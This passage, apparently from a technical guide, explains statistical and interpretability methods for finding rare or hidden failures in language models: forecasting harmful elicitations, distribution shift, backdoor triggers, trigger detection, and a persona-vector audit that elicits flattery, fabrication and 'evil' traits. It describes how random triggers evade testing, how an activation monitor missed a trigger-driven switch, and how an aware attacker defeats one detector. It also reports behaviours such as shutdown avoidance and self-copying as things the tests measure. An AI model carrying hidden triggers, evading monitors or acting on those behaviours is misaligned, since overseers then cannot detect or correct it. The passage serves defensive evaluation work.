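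Estimating how *many* paths remain is harder. Böhme used a related formula that also uses the number of paths seen exactly twice. The reported figures imply an estimated total of about 6,400 paths after 12 hours and about 5,200 after 24, but the fuzzer had found 5,392 by the end of a week.

These estimates cover only the inputs the fuzzer can generate. If the fuzzer uses what it has already found to choose its next inputs, the standard estimators also substantially underestimate the remaining risk, and an engineer who relies on them might need to test for orders of magnitude longer (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021, *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*). The same caution applies to people who test language models by following up on promising attacks.

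For a language model, the result also depends on how the tester sorts behavior into types. If the only types are "refused" and "complied", both will soon appear many times and the estimate will be zero. The same labels would hide an agent's false claim that it had issued a refund, just as the "send email" state did in the agent logs.

### Forecasting from near misses

A model may pass a test that it came close to failing, and one harmless reply doesn't show how close it came. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a reply to it will show a particular behavior. Researchers can estimate this probability by sampling many replies or, if the behavior is giving one specific reply, calculate it directly from the model's token probabilities.

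Jones and colleagues then forecast how high the elicitation probability will be for the worst query in a much larger set. If p(n) is the value that only one query in n exceeds, their formula is

−ln p(n) = C × n^(−β).

They find C and β from the ten highest probabilities in the test set. The formula comes from extreme value theory, which describes how the largest values in a sample behave, and it holds for many distributions but not all.

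For example, suppose that −ln p is 10 for the worst query in 100 and 5 for the worst in 1,000. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries then halves −ln p.

| Queries | −ln p | Elicitation probability of the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.7% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.5 | 8% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.25 | 29% |

A tester who tried each of the first 1,000 queries once would probably see nothing wrong, but could still predict that a serious failure was likely in 100,000 queries.

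Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability of a harmful response to any single query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fits a curve to all the probabilities instead of only the highest ones, were too low 72% of the time.

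The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the ones that missed must have been off by a typical factor of at least 3,000. The method did better on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere, with an average error of five percentage points. That error was 14 points when no prompt in the test set had made the bad choice more likely than not.

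In their furthest-reaching forecasts, Jones and colleagues used 100 queries to predict the chance that at least one reply in 500,000 would contain a specific harmful answer, an extrapolation by a factor of 5,000. Going from 10,000 tests to a billion conversations is a factor of 100,000. They expect the method to extend that far, but they haven't tested it.

### Changing use and deliberate attacks

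All these methods assume that future conversations will resemble the tested ones. Suppose a model fails in half of all conversations about a certain kind of medical device, and such conversations make up one in 100,000 during testing. The overall failure rate is five in a million, so 10,000 tests have a 95% chance of finding no failures. If a hospital chain then adopts the product and such conversations rise to 2% of the total, the same model's failure rate becomes 1%. That is more than 30 times the 0.03% limit that the rule of three gives after 10,000 tests without a failure.

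A Good–Turing estimate fails in the same situation, because the new customers may elicit types of behavior that almost never occurred in the tested conversations. Forecasts from near misses fail if the new conversations have a different distribution of elicitation probabilities. Testers can partly correct for this by repeating the estimates on recent conversations, but the estimates will always be somewhat out of date.

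An attacker chooses inputs to make the model fail. Even one who only repeats ordinary attempts has an advantage. If a failure occurs at a rate of 3 in 10,000, a run of 10,000 tests will miss it about 5% of the time, and an attacker who makes 10,000 attempts has a 95% chance of triggering the failure at least once. Attackers who learn from each reply can do much better.

Secret triggers are an extreme case of rare behavior. A random five-token phrase would almost never occur in a billion ordinary conversations, so the statistical limits can be correct for ordinary users but not apply to someone who knows the phrase. If only the exact phrase works, testers can't forecast the behavior from similar phrases, because the probability of eliciting it jumps from almost zero to almost one.

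### Looking for hidden behavior from the inside

Researchers can sometimes find signs of a backdoor without knowing its trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues take a clean model and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The clean model learns how the suspect normally works but not the hidden behavior. They then run both models on other prompts and look for unusually large differences.

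One test model quoted Voldemort whenever a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. On such prompts, the difference between the models was about 204 standard deviations above its usual level, compared with 3.7 on similar prompts that didn't trigger the behavior. The model reconstructed from Hubinger and colleagues' work gave weaker results, with 15 standard deviations for the trigger and 6 for near misses.

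The method doesn't need the exact trigger because related prompts also score fairly high. An auditor can read the highest-scoring prompts and look for a common theme. But the researchers deliberately included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers. They argue that any large collection would contain such prompts, which is plausible when the trigger is Harry Potter but much less so when it is a random string.

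Khilar looks for the trigger in the weights, without running the suspect model. The method compares the suspect model's fine-tuning changes with those in several clean fine-tunes of the same original model, then ranks every token by how unusually strong an effect the suspect model's changes have on it. For all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. One token can be enough to work out the rest when the trigger is a natural phrase. For a random five-token trigger, knowing one token but not its position still leaves about 3 × 10^19 possibilities. Khilar also found that an attacker who knows the method can defeat it without weakening the backdoor.

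Finding where a model recognizes a trigger may not reveal what controls the behavior. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studies harmless triggers that make a model switch from English to French or German. Some sparse-autoencoder features separated prompts with the trigger from those without it almost perfectly but had no control over the switch. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines an open model that switches to French in response to a nine-token Latin trigger. Language probes still classified the activations as English well into the later layers, so a monitor checking those activations for signs of French would have missed the coming switch.

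### An audit of 53 traits

Auditors can also search for behaviors without looking for triggers. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) used persona vectors to test two open models, Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, for 53 traits. For each trait, they steered the model at increasing strengths and had a judge model score the answers from 0 to 100.

They call a trait natural if it scored at least 70 without steering and steering added little. A trait is steerable if it scored below 70 but steering raised it by at least ten points. It is intractable if steering had little effect, or if the model refused to write the examples needed to compute the vector.

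| Kind of trait | Number of traits | Qwen3-8B: natural, steerable, intractable | gpt-oss-20b: natural, steerable, intractable |
|---|---|---|---|
| behavior as a therapist | 17 | 6, 10, 1 | 6, 10, 1 |
| general style and personality | 19 | 3, 16, 0 | 7, 7, 4 (without "evil") |
| behavior as a schoolteacher | 8 | 6, 2, 0 | 7, 1, 0 |
| behavior as an agent | 9 | 9, 0, 0 | 9, 0, 0 |

Ordinary prompts would have been a poor guide to the steerable traits, which included flattery, exaggeration and making things up. The three trait categories aren't natural kinds of mode, because they depend partly on the chosen cutoff. When Zeng and colleagues changed the required gain from ten points to five or 15, up to ten traits per model changed category.

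The missing trait, "evil", shows why failing to find a mode doesn't prove the model lacks it. gpt-oss-20b refused to write evil examples, so the researchers couldn't compute the vector in the usual way. Instead, they computed it from a version that someone else had fine-tuned to be less restrained, then added it to the original model. The average evil score rose to 62, with a spread of 44 points. If that spread is a standard deviation, it is close to the maximum possible for this average (about 49), so most answers must have scored either very high or very low. In some of the harmless answers, the model began reasoning toward harmful content and then returned to its safety rules.

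Traits also interfered with each other, which testing each trait separately would not have revealed. Zeng and colleagues steered Qwen toward all 171 pairs of the general traits, and in 40 pairs both traits became much weaker than when steered alone. This happened only when both traits were steerable.

The audit has several weaknesses. The researchers used gpt-oss-20b to judge both its own answers and Qwen's, and they didn't compare the persona vectors with random directions. In response to the questions about agents, the model only described what it would do, which may differ from what it does with real tools. An auditor also has to name a trait before computing its vector, so the method can't find a behavior that nobody has thought of. And because steering changes the activations directly, it can't show which input, if any, would cause the same behavior when the model is in use.
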